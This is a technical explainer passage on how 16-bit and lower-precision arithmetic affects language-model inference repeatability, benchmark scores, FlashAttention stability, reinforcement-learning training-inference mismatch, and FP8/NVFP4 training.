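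Two programs can also round at different points. A kernel that combines two operations may keep the intermediate result in FP32, while separate kernels store it in BF16 (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026, *Where Rounding Happens Matters*). Such differences can make reinforcement learning fail.

### From one token to a different answer

Many tests use greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, in which the program always picks the most probable token. This removes the random choice, so the same prompt should always give the same text. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can swap them. Yuan and colleagues show one such swap between two BF16 answers to the same question:

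| Next token | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 means the scores for "know" and "have" were 0.125 apart in the first answer, while in the second they were equal. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so the swap is consistent with the score for "know" changing by a single rounding step. FP16 steps in the same range are one eighth as large.

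After this point, one answer continues from "know" and the other from "have", so the next probabilities can differ by far more than a rounding error. One answer might set up the problem differently, catch a mistake that the other misses, or reach the token limit before it finishes. A longer chain of reasoning has more close choices, and more text after each swap in which the answers can diverge.

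Many token swaps are harmless. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The full answers included 80 different texts.

### How much scores and answers vary

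Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran every test with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviations across these settings on AIME 2024. The standard deviation for length is averaged over the questions.

| Model | Accuracy (points): BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length (tokens): BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
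|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 settings means that the best and worst scores were at least 17 points apart. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 30 answers was correct, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so for this model greedy decoding in BF16 was about as unpredictable as random sampling. The spread is much smaller on longer tests. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 points for the four models.

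The effect of the format is clearer in the text of the answers. For the 7-billion-weight reasoning model on MATH500, at least two of the 12 answers differed on 99.6% of the problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. (The FP32 figure is from the paper's detailed table; its main text gives 2.2%.) Where answers differed, the first difference came after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

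*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that individual answers can be unstable even when the average is stable. It tested BF16 models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using greedy decoding on an SGLang server, and changed only how many problems the server handled at once.

| Model | Problems with different text | Problems with a different answer | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
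| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71%, 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.62%, 94.92% |

Most changes in wording left the answer alone, and the changes in correctness largely cancelled out.

### Making answers repeatable

Computing in FP32 makes swaps rare, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer to FP32 before using it. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the problems gave differing texts. But the order of addition still varies, so identical output isn't guaranteed.

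Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem by adding each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used a single kernel configuration for every batch size. For attention, it fixed the size of the pieces the cache is split into, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Standard software might use four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, though they were no more exact than before because the arithmetic was still in BF16.

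Repeatable output is slower to produce. The new matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's. A test server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable output. In *LLM-42* (2026), when one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

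Newer methods add less running time. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels but always runs them on a batch of the same shape, which adds 5.4–6.9% to the running time. In the same tests, the batch-invariant mode of the server software vLLM more than doubled the running time. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and holds constant only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang. However, Detent's settings have to suit the expected traffic, and one test took over four times as long with settings tuned for a different workload.

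These methods give identical results only on the same type of GPU with the same software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a method that does FP32 arithmetic on the ordinary cores, in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. Matrix multiplications with the weights then gave identical results on all three types of GPU. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads the weights from memory in BF16. It doesn't fix the order of addition in attention.

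### Comparing benchmark scores

Inference software can change a score through its default settings as well as through rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in FP16 with six inference programs, using greedy decoding and one request at a time on an H100. One reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program, 61.9% with Ollama, and between 73.5% and 78.3% with the other four. Pape and colleagues trace such gaps partly to rounding and partly to different default settings, so the full 16.6-point difference shouldn't be attributed to 16-bit arithmetic.

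Small gaps between models' scores are the least reliable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Qwen3 4B beat a DeepSeek model 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference program. With another program, it lost 35.4% to 35.9%, a difference of one question. Pape and colleagues also searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that the papers rarely state which inference software was used.

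Testing two models with the same software and hardware removes differences in default settings but not rounding noise, because rounding changes different tokens in each model's output. Making each run repeatable doesn't remove the noise either. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with two fixed kernel configurations that both give repeatable output, and it scored 93.48% with one and 94.16% with the other. Repeating either test would have given the same score, without showing how much it depended on the choice of kernels.

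Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several random answers per question and reporting the average score with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. With 64 random answers to each AIME question, the standard deviation of the average score across settings was 0.2 to 0.9 points in BF16 and 0 to 0.7 in FP32, so most of BF16's disadvantage had disappeared. Even with many answers per question, a lead of a few points on 30 questions is weak evidence that one model is better at mathematics in general.

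## Training runs that fail because of 16-bit rounding

Rounding errors during training alter the weights that the next step starts from. This usually does little harm because errors in random directions mostly cancel, but researchers have traced two kinds of failure to errors that don't cancel. In one, the loss suddenly explodes when a common attention program runs in BF16. The other affects reinforcement learning, where the program that generates the answers rounds differently from the one that trains on them.

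### Loss explosions with FlashAttention

In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by the other tokens' keys gives a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A text of N tokens has an N × N table of scores. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, works through the table in blocks and never writes all of it to memory, so its memory use grows with N instead of N².

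From 2023 on, people training small GPT-2 language models in BF16 with FlashAttention reported that the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then shot up. Standard attention or FP32 prevented this but made training slower. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the cause. They recorded the training data of a run that failed and replayed it in the same order in every later run, so that only the arithmetic differed. Then they changed one part at a time:

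| Change to the 12-layer model | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole score table at once, not in blocks | Loss exploded |
| Use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | Loss exploded |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute the output of 6 of the 12 attention heads in FP32 | Stable |
| Compute only the product of weights and values in FP32 | Stable |

The problem therefore came from one multiplication in one layer.

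### How the errors became one-sided

The softmax raises e to the power of each score. To avoid overflow, the program first subtracts the largest score in the row, m, from all of them. Token t, with score s, gets the weight

p = e^(s − m)

and the program divides by the sum of all the weights at the end. The token with the highest score gets e⁰, which is exactly 1. If a second token's score is within about 0.002 of the highest, its weight also rounds to 1 in BF16.

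Multiplying by 1 leaves a value unchanged, so the weighted sum now contains two unaltered BF16 numbers. Nearly all values were negative in the part of the output that Qiu and Yao examined. The sum of two BF16 numbers with the same sign and exponent needs one more bit than BF16 has. The sum fits if that bit is 0, but lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers if it is 1. The rule for ties would round these halfway sums up about as often as down.

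But the chip adds in FP32, and the total also includes many small terms from other tokens, most of them negative. These push the total just past the halfway point, so it always rounds away from zero. In Qiu and Yao's worked example, the large terms add up to −4.703125, halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875. A tie would round to −4.6875, which has the even mantissa. The small terms bring the total to −4.70399, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the extra bit is 0, rounding removes the small terms. The resulting error is positive but only as large as those terms, about 0.0009 in this example, so the output is too negative on average.

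Weights below 1 don't have this effect. The product of such a weight and a value usually has a mix of ones and zeros in its low bits, so rounding up and down roughly balance.

### Why the errors added up

For each token, the backward pass computes a number δ by multiplying the attention output by its gradient, feature by feature, and adding up the products. In the affected features, the error in the output and the gradient were both negative, so their product was positive and δ came out too large.

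The resulting error in the gradient for the layer's query weights is

exact gradient − computed gradient = α × sum over tokens of (error in δ) × M

where α is a constant and M is a matrix for that token, the product of a weighted sum of keys and the layer's input. Each M has rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. If the matrices pointed in different directions, the errors would still largely cancel. Qiu and Yao found that they were very similar for different tokens and different training steps, so every step pushed the weights in nearly the same direction.

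The more errors there are, the more it matters whether they share a sign. Ten thousand errors of equal size and random sign add up to about 100 times a single error, while ten thousand with the same sign add up to 10,000 times. Qiu and Yao tracked the total error in δ over the 100 steps before the failure and found it consistently positive. The query weights grew abnormally large, the numbers computed from them grew too, and the loss exploded.

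### A small change to the softmax

The repair changes only the number the program subtracts from the scores. When several tokens tie for the highest score m, the program subtracts 2m instead of m if m is positive, and nothing if m is negative. Two tokens tied at a score of 3 then get weights of e^(3 − 6), or about 0.05, instead of 1. The division at the end cancels the change, so in exact arithmetic the output is the same.

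With this change, the small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps in BF16 with each of two optimisers, and a larger version trained for 100,000 steps, all without an explosion. This supports the explanation better than the FP32 tests do, because the new softmax keeps BF16 and removes only the ties that made the errors one-sided. The FP32 tests show only that less rounding error helps. A small fixed offset doesn't work, because it makes the weights round consistently in one direction.

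Qiu and Yao analyze one failure in one family of small models, though they saw it on three types of chip, including one from Huawei. They found the same tied scores and similar matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but they don't claim that this model would fail. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which about 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16 and none did in TF32, though those divergences may have had other causes.

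Ties are more likely with "attention sinks", tokens that receive high scores from most other tokens, often because they come first in the text. Many newer models normalise queries and keys before multiplying them. Qiu and Yao suggest that this helps by making the matrices M less alike, so the errors no longer build up.

### Two programs with the same weights

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model generates several answers to a problem, a checker marks them, and the training step makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. An inference program such as vLLM runs the model to generate the answers, because it produces successive tokens quickly. A separate training program then recomputes the token probabilities of each finished answer and updates the weights.

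Both programs load the same weights, but they use different kernels, add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so their probabilities differ slightly. Let μ(y) be the probability that the inference program gives to an answer y, and π(y) the probability that the training program gives to it. In reinforcement learning, μ and π are called policies, and the difference between them is the training-inference mismatch.

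The difference is small for most tokens but accumulates over an answer. Ke and colleagues measured it in BF16 for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and found that the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by an average of 0.00065 per token. The answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the differences added up to 3.65 per answer. The inference program therefore typically gave an answer about 38 (e^3.65) times the probability that the training program gave it.

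This mismatch biases the gradient. Let A(y) be the advantage of an answer, its score minus the average score for that problem. To raise the expected score under π, the training program needs the gradient

sum over all answers of π(y) × A(y) × ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more probable fastest. There are far too many possible answers to add up, so the program averages over a sample. But the sample comes from the inference program, and the average is therefore an estimate of

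sum over all answers of μ(y) × A(y) × ∇log π(y)

An answer with μ = 0.03 and π = 0.02 counts 1.5 times as much as it should. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value.

Qi and colleagues point out a second problem, which they call the deployment gap. Even with an unbiased gradient, training improves the model's answers under π, but users receive answers from an inference program.

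### Correcting the gradient

Importance sampling removes the bias by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). In the example this ratio is two thirds, which cancels the factor of 1.5. In the sum, μ(y) × π(y)/μ(y) equals π(y), so the average again estimates the intended gradient.

The ratios vary widely for long answers, and a few answers with large ratios can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling limits the ratio to a maximum, such as 3. Masked importance sampling drops answers whose ratio exceeds the maximum. Both make the gradient less noisy but bring back some bias.

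Some methods apply a separate ratio to each token, and these ratios vary much less. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this corrects only the choice of the next token, not the choice of all the earlier tokens, which the inference program also made.

The correction also takes compute. Most software for this purpose uses GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem and often makes several updates with one batch. GRPO already uses the ratio between the new and old weights' probabilities, both computed by the training program, and limits the updates when this ratio moves too far from 1. Existing corrections add a second ratio, between the old weights' probabilities in the training program and those in the inference program. The training program needs an extra forward pass to compute its old probabilities.

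Qi and colleagues estimate that this adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. That figure fits if writing the answers counts as one forward pass and the backward pass as two, so that the extra pass raises the total from four units of work to five. Compared with the training program's forward and backward passes alone, the extra pass adds a third. A plain policy gradient with importance sampling avoids the extra pass by dividing the training program's new probability directly by the inference program's old one.

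### Switching to FP16

Qi and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of running both programs in FP16. The gaps between adjacent numbers are an eighth as large in FP16 as in BF16, so differences between the programs cause smaller errors. The researchers argue that BF16's wide range matters less at this stage because pretraining has already settled how large the numbers in the network are. Loss scaling handles gradients that would otherwise underflow.

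They first compared the two programs without training. The mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and it grew much faster with answer length in BF16.

For the training tests, the researchers chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound method should bring its training accuracy close to 100%. They ran each method in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat, on eight A100s.

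| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated ratio per token | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO, masked ratio per answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the FP16 model scored 39% and the stable BF16 model 34%. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered in FP16, and even GRPO without a correction trained well.

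Another test varied the number formats of the training and inference programs separately. Training in BF16 was stable when the inference program used FP32, but generating the answers then took nearly three times as long. Using FP16 in both programs gave the smallest mismatch and the best results at normal speed.

FP16's advantage over BF16 held in several other settings. A Llama model with 3 billion weights became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but not in FP16. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps. FP16 also gave higher rewards for a model with 14 billion weights and for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

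Qi and colleagues warn that very large models might overflow FP16's range, as Nazemi and colleagues' largest model later did, and they don't claim that FP16 is always the best choice. The controlled comparisons were also limited to mathematics problems.

In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with their own training software and Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The average difference between the two programs' log-probabilities was 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, a nearly eightfold reduction. The FP16 run reached positive rewards after about 15 steps and the BF16 run after about 30, but their final rewards differed by less than 0.03. So BF16 training doesn't always collapse or produce a worse model.

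In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found another way BF16 can distort training. Their software rounded log-probabilities to BF16 before computing the ratio between new and old probabilities. For log-probabilities between −8 and −16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so each rounding can change a probability by up to about 3%. Rounding made the ratio hit its upper limit more often and its lower limit less often. This kept rare tokens from becoming more probable as quickly, and the model's answers became less varied.

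They then trained Qwen3-8B to operate simulated apps, using FP16 and computing the ratio in full precision. With one common algorithm, variety increased during training, whereas it had collapsed before. This supports the case for finer arithmetic on a task other than mathematics, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of FP16 because they made both changes together.

### Keeping BF16 and aligning the rounding

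Ke and colleagues, at ByteDance and Peking University, kept BF16 and changed where the training program rounds. They started with a test of compilation, in which software merges several operations into one fused kernel. They ran vLLM and the training program, Hugging Face Transformers, each with and without compilation:

| vLLM (writes the answers) | Transformers (trains) | Result |
|---|---|---|
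| Compiled | Compiled | Stable |
| Not compiled | Not compiled | Stable |
| Compiled | Not compiled | Collapsed |
| Not compiled | Compiled | Collapsed |

Merging operations changes the rounding, because a fused kernel can keep intermediate results in FP32. Ke and colleagues found three places in the Qwen models where this happens. One is the rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. For a pair a and b and an angle φ, the first new number is

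a × cos φ − b × sin φ

If the two products are 1.003 and 0.5, separate kernels round 1.003 to 1 before subtracting and get 0.5. A fused kernel subtracts before rounding and gets 0.503, which rounds to 0.5039.

The other two places are the function inside each feed-forward layer (SwiGLU) and the step that adds a layer's output to its input and rescales the sum (residual RMSNorm). By default, vLLM compiles these operations and Transformers doesn't. Ke and colleagues changed the training program to keep intermediate results at these places in FP32 and round only the final results. They left vLLM, the matrix multiplications, the attention kernels and the training objective unchanged.

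They tested four models: a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning, and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. In ordinary BF16 training, all four improved at first and then lost accuracy. With the rounding aligned at all three places, none collapsed. Aligning the rotary-position path alone was also enough in every run. (In the Qwen3 models, this path includes the normalisation of queries and keys.)

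The table shows how much each change reduced the mismatch before training and how much time it added to the forward and backward passes. These measurements don't include the 4-billion-weight model.

| Model | Rotary path: mismatch | Rotary path: time | All three: mismatch | All three: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −22.1% | +1.59% | −25.5% | +10.92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.4% | +2.04% | −9.1% | +7.82% |
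| Qwen3-8B-Base | −8.9% | +0.90% | −12.5% | +5.33% |

The rotary path therefore added between 0.90% and 2.04% to this part of the work, and less to the whole run, which also includes generating the answers. Aligning the rotary path didn't increase peak memory use.

The experiments covered two sets of mathematics problems and one family of architectures. Other models may round at different places, and engineers would have to find those places by inspecting both programs.

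### Too few mantissa bits or two different programs

Qi and colleagues call BF16's low precision the root cause of the mismatch, but Ke and colleagues' compilation test is hard to explain by low precision alone. Training collapsed when they compiled vLLM but not the training program, and turning off compilation in vLLM restored stability. Without compilation, vLLM rounds to BF16 more often, which lowers its precision, but it rounds at the same places as the training program.

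Removing the mismatch completely has the same effect. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, an inference program that computes exactly the same probabilities as the training program because it uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights began to deteriorate after 280 steps with vLLM, and its reward on new problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and its reward reached 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion weights was also much more stable with VeXact.

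The same work supports Qi and colleagues' point about the deployment gap. In an early test, when the training program used vLLM's probabilities as the old ones, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update. With VeXact, all moved in the right direction.

These results suggest that differences between the programs cause the collapse, and that the number format determines how large those differences become. If the two programs round at different places, each extra rounding causes a larger error in BF16 than in FP16. Aligning the programs can prevent the collapse by removing some of the differences, and using FP16 can prevent it by making all of them smaller.

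Nazemi and colleagues at Nvidia distinguished collapse from slow learning. In their tests, BF16 training collapsed only when vLLM's compiler optimisations were on. Turning them off prevented the collapse and added less than 2% to the time per step. This held for two models and every vLLM version they used, from 0.12 to 0.17. They hadn't tested later versions, and the newest was already 0.33.

They then removed the mismatch by making the two programs' probabilities identical, and FP16 still needed fewer steps than BF16 to reach the same reward. This was because rounding often leaves BF16 weights unchanged after small updates. To check this, they simulated formats with BF16's exponent and 8, 9 or 10 mantissa bits. Each extra bit made learning faster, and with 10 bits the model learned about as fast as in FP16.

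Some of the FP16 advantage that Qi and colleagues found may therefore come from faster learning rather than a smaller mismatch. Faster learning could help explain the gap between 95% and 99% training accuracy, since the BF16 run in that comparison was stable. In Nazemi and colleagues' runs, BF16 usually caught up on competition problems later in training. Doubling the learning rate also let BF16 keep pace with FP16, but the model then drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point, which can make it lose more of what it had already learned.

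The average size of the mismatch does not reliably predict whether a run will collapse. Aligning the rotary path in Qwen3-1.7B reduced the average by only 3.4% but prevented the collapse. In *Relax*, reducing the average by a factor of nearly eight barely changed the final reward. Errors in some places may do more harm than errors of the same size elsewhere, much as the one-sided errors did in FlashAttention.

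Ke and colleagues found some indirect support for this. Whether a number rounds up or down depends on where it lies between two neighbouring BF16 numbers. For the outputs of matrix multiplications, these positions were spread almost evenly, so the rounding errors should largely cancel. The positions were spread much less evenly at the three places where the programs round differently. An uneven spread can produce errors that don't cancel, but they didn't show that such errors caused the collapses.

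Many runs improve for hundreds of steps before they collapse, which a fixed rounding difference also can't explain. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch grew during training, along with the noise in the gradient. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects. A low learning rate wastes time early in training, so they start with the normal rate and later halve it repeatedly, timing the cuts by when the answers suddenly become longer. This kept training stable for models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

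They also list switching to FP16 among the remedies that failed to prevent collapse, which conflicts with Qi and colleagues' results. The two groups used different models, data and settings, so FP16 may only delay the collapse in some runs. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before a collapse, until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, although both used the same weights. Rounding differences of a fraction of a percent can't produce such a gap unless amplified, so both the rounding and how training responds to it probably matter.

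Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because a tiny difference can make the router send a token to another subnetwork with entirely different weights. Rollout routing replay records the router's choices while the model writes an answer and reuses them in training. In *Relax*, this reduced the log-probability mismatch by about 38% and added 1.9% to the time per step. The reward followed the same course with and without replay, so the smaller mismatch did not produce a better model in that test.

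For an existing BF16 system, the easiest first step is to check whether the two programs use the same compiler settings. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, describes a more thorough procedure in which engineers trace differing probabilities back to individual operations, correct faulty code or precision settings, and compare the whole model again. Switching to FP16 takes less work than this procedure, provided the model's numbers stay within FP16's range.

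## Going below 16 bits, and what it costs

The 8-bit and 4-bit formats offer more speed in exchange for much coarser numbers. An 8-bit number has 256 possible bit patterns and a 4-bit number only 16. Peak throughput on Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubles with each halving of the bits, but training speeds up much less. In a comparison based on language models with 8 billion weights, Nvidia measured these training speeds on the B200:

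| Format | Peak, relative to BF16 | Measured trillion FLOP/s per GPU | Measured speed, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 1,165 | 1 |
| FP8 | 2 | 1,547 | 1.33 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1,850 | 1.59 |

Both speedups fit Amdahl's law if the multiplications that change format take up half the time of a BF16 step. Doubling the speed of that half leaves 75% of the old time, a speedup of 1.33, and quadrupling it leaves 62.5%, a speedup of 1.6. On that estimate, the whole step would run only twice as fast even if those multiplications took no time. The estimate is rough, because the NVFP4 run left its last four layers in BF16 and processed twice as many texts at a time. Still, going below 16 bits offers a smaller speedup than the factor of 2 to 4 that mixed precision usually brought over FP32.

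### Scaling one block of numbers

An FP4 number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Its magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The software therefore divides numbers by a scale factor to bring them into range before rounding them, and the chip later multiplies the result by the same factor.

Using one scale factor for a whole matrix works badly because a single very large number, called an outlier, makes the factor so large that most other numbers round to zero. Block scaling limits the damage by giving each small group of numbers its own factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, describes a format that gives each block of 16 numbers a scale factor in FP8. A second factor, in FP32, applies to the whole matrix and keeps the block factors within the range of FP8.

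Suppose the largest number in a matrix is 10.5, and the largest in one of its blocks is 0.9.

1. The matrix factor is 6 × 448 ÷ 10.5 = 256, where 6 is the largest FP4 number and 448 the largest FP8 number.
2. To turn 0.9 into 6, the block factor should be 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15. Multiplied by the matrix factor, this is 38.4. The nearest FP8 number is 40, so the software stores 40. The factor actually in use is 40 ÷ 256 = 0.15625.
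3. The software divides every number in the block by 0.15625 and rounds it to the nearest FP4 number.

The table shows seven of the 16 numbers. The last column gives the result of using a single factor of 10.5 ÷ 6 = 1.75 for the whole matrix.

| Original | Divided by 0.15625 | Stored in FP4 | Value it stands for | With one factor for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.938 | 0.875 |
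| 0.75 | 4.80 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| −0.52 | −3.33 | −3 | −0.469 | −0.875 |
| 0.31 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.234 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −0.70 | −0.5 | −0.078 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Block scaling keeps the rough pattern of the numbers, most of which is lost with the single factor. Individual errors are still large (17% for 0.75), and training depends on them partly cancelling out in long sums. The matrix unit multiplies two blocks number by number, adds up the products, multiplies the sum by both block factors and adds the result to a higher-precision total. Each number takes up 4.5 bits, including its share of the block factor.

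MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as factors. In the example, the software would have to round the factor up from 0.15 to 0.25. The largest number would then become 3.6 and round to 4, so no number in the block would be stored as 6. FP8 has a wider range, so each factor can cover more numbers. Nvidia's FP8 method uses one factor for each 128-by-128 block of weights and one for every 128 neighbouring activations or gradients.

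### What stays in 16 or 32 bits

Even a "4-bit" training run does much of its work in longer formats. The table describes the two runs in Nvidia's report, both of which trained the same 62-block model with 12 billion weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights.

| Part | FP8 run | NVFP4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in most linear layers | FP8 | NVFP4 |
| Linear layers kept in BF16 | First block and last two | First two blocks and last eight |
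| Attention, embeddings, normalisation, output layer | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights, Adam's averages, accumulated gradients | FP32 | FP32 |
| Sums exchanged between chips that share a layer | BF16 | BF16 |

The NVFP4 run left 16% of the linear layers in BF16. The last layers need this most. In tests on a model with 1.2 billion weights, training converged when the last four blocks stayed in BF16 but not when only the first four did. Rounding errors in the weight gradients tended to be largest near the end of the network. The master weights and Adam's averages stay in FP32, so they still take 12 bytes per weight.

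*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) moves more of the training step to 4 bits, including the optimiser and part of attention. It keeps three of the attention products in BF16 because two of them produced much larger errors in 4 bits. The tests trained a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so they do not measure its speed.

### FP8 becomes routine

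In November 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) still gave BF16 as the format for leading models such as Llama 3, and described FP8 pretraining as something developers were working towards. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its report on DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model trained mostly with FP8 multiplications. Within a year, Nvidia described FP8 training as widely adopted in its report, and used a method modelled on DeepSeek's as the baseline for judging 4-bit training.

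In 2026 FP8 was established enough for other methods to build on it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an existing FP8 training system with FP32 master weights. DeepSeek added 4-bit weights to this system only after pretraining. Nvidia, meanwhile, had begun pretraining its own large models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format.

Nvidia's tests on models with 8 billion weights support the move to FP8. After 1 trillion tokens, the FP8 loss curves were still very close to the BF16 ones. Llama 3 8B scored 46.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when trained in BF16, and 46.0% and 46.6% when trained in two variants of FP8. On another dataset, it scored 52.7% with BF16 and 52.5% and 53.7% with FP8.

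### Ten trillion tokens in 4 bits

Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model was the first publicly documented test of 4-bit training over trillions of tokens. Simply rounding every linear layer to NVFP4 makes training diverge early, so the engineers combined the BF16 layers with three other techniques:

- **Random Hadamard transforms** spread outliers over several numbers. The software multiplies each group of 16 numbers by a matrix whose entries are all 1/4 or −1/4. In a smaller version with four numbers, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4), which needs a much smaller range. Transforming both inputs of a matrix product in matching ways leaves the product unchanged, apart from rounding. Nvidia applied this only when computing weight gradients, since it made the other products less accurate.
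- **Two-dimensional blocks** keep the weights consistent. The forward pass divides a weight matrix into blocks along its rows, and the backward pass along its columns, so the same weight could round to two different values. The gradient would then belong to a slightly different network. A shared factor for each square of 16 by 16 weights prevents this.
- **Stochastic rounding** of the gradients stops rounding errors from building up in one direction. It has to stay out of the forward pass. Applied to weights or activations, it made training diverge, probably because its individual errors are larger than those of round-to-nearest.

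Removing any one of these from the 12-billion-weight run made the loss worse. Some details mattered only at that size. Randomly flipping signs in the Hadamard matrix, for example, made no difference in a model a tenth the size.

For most of the run, the NVFP4 loss on new text was less than 1% above the FP8 loss. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% in the last fifth of training, when the learning rate falls. Test scores differed in both directions:

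| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Programming is the only area where NVFP4 did worse on every test, by about 5% in relative terms. That may be chance, since programming scores varied by about 6% when Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained the same model three times with the same method in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*. The loss is much less noisy, and NVFP4's was clearly worse.

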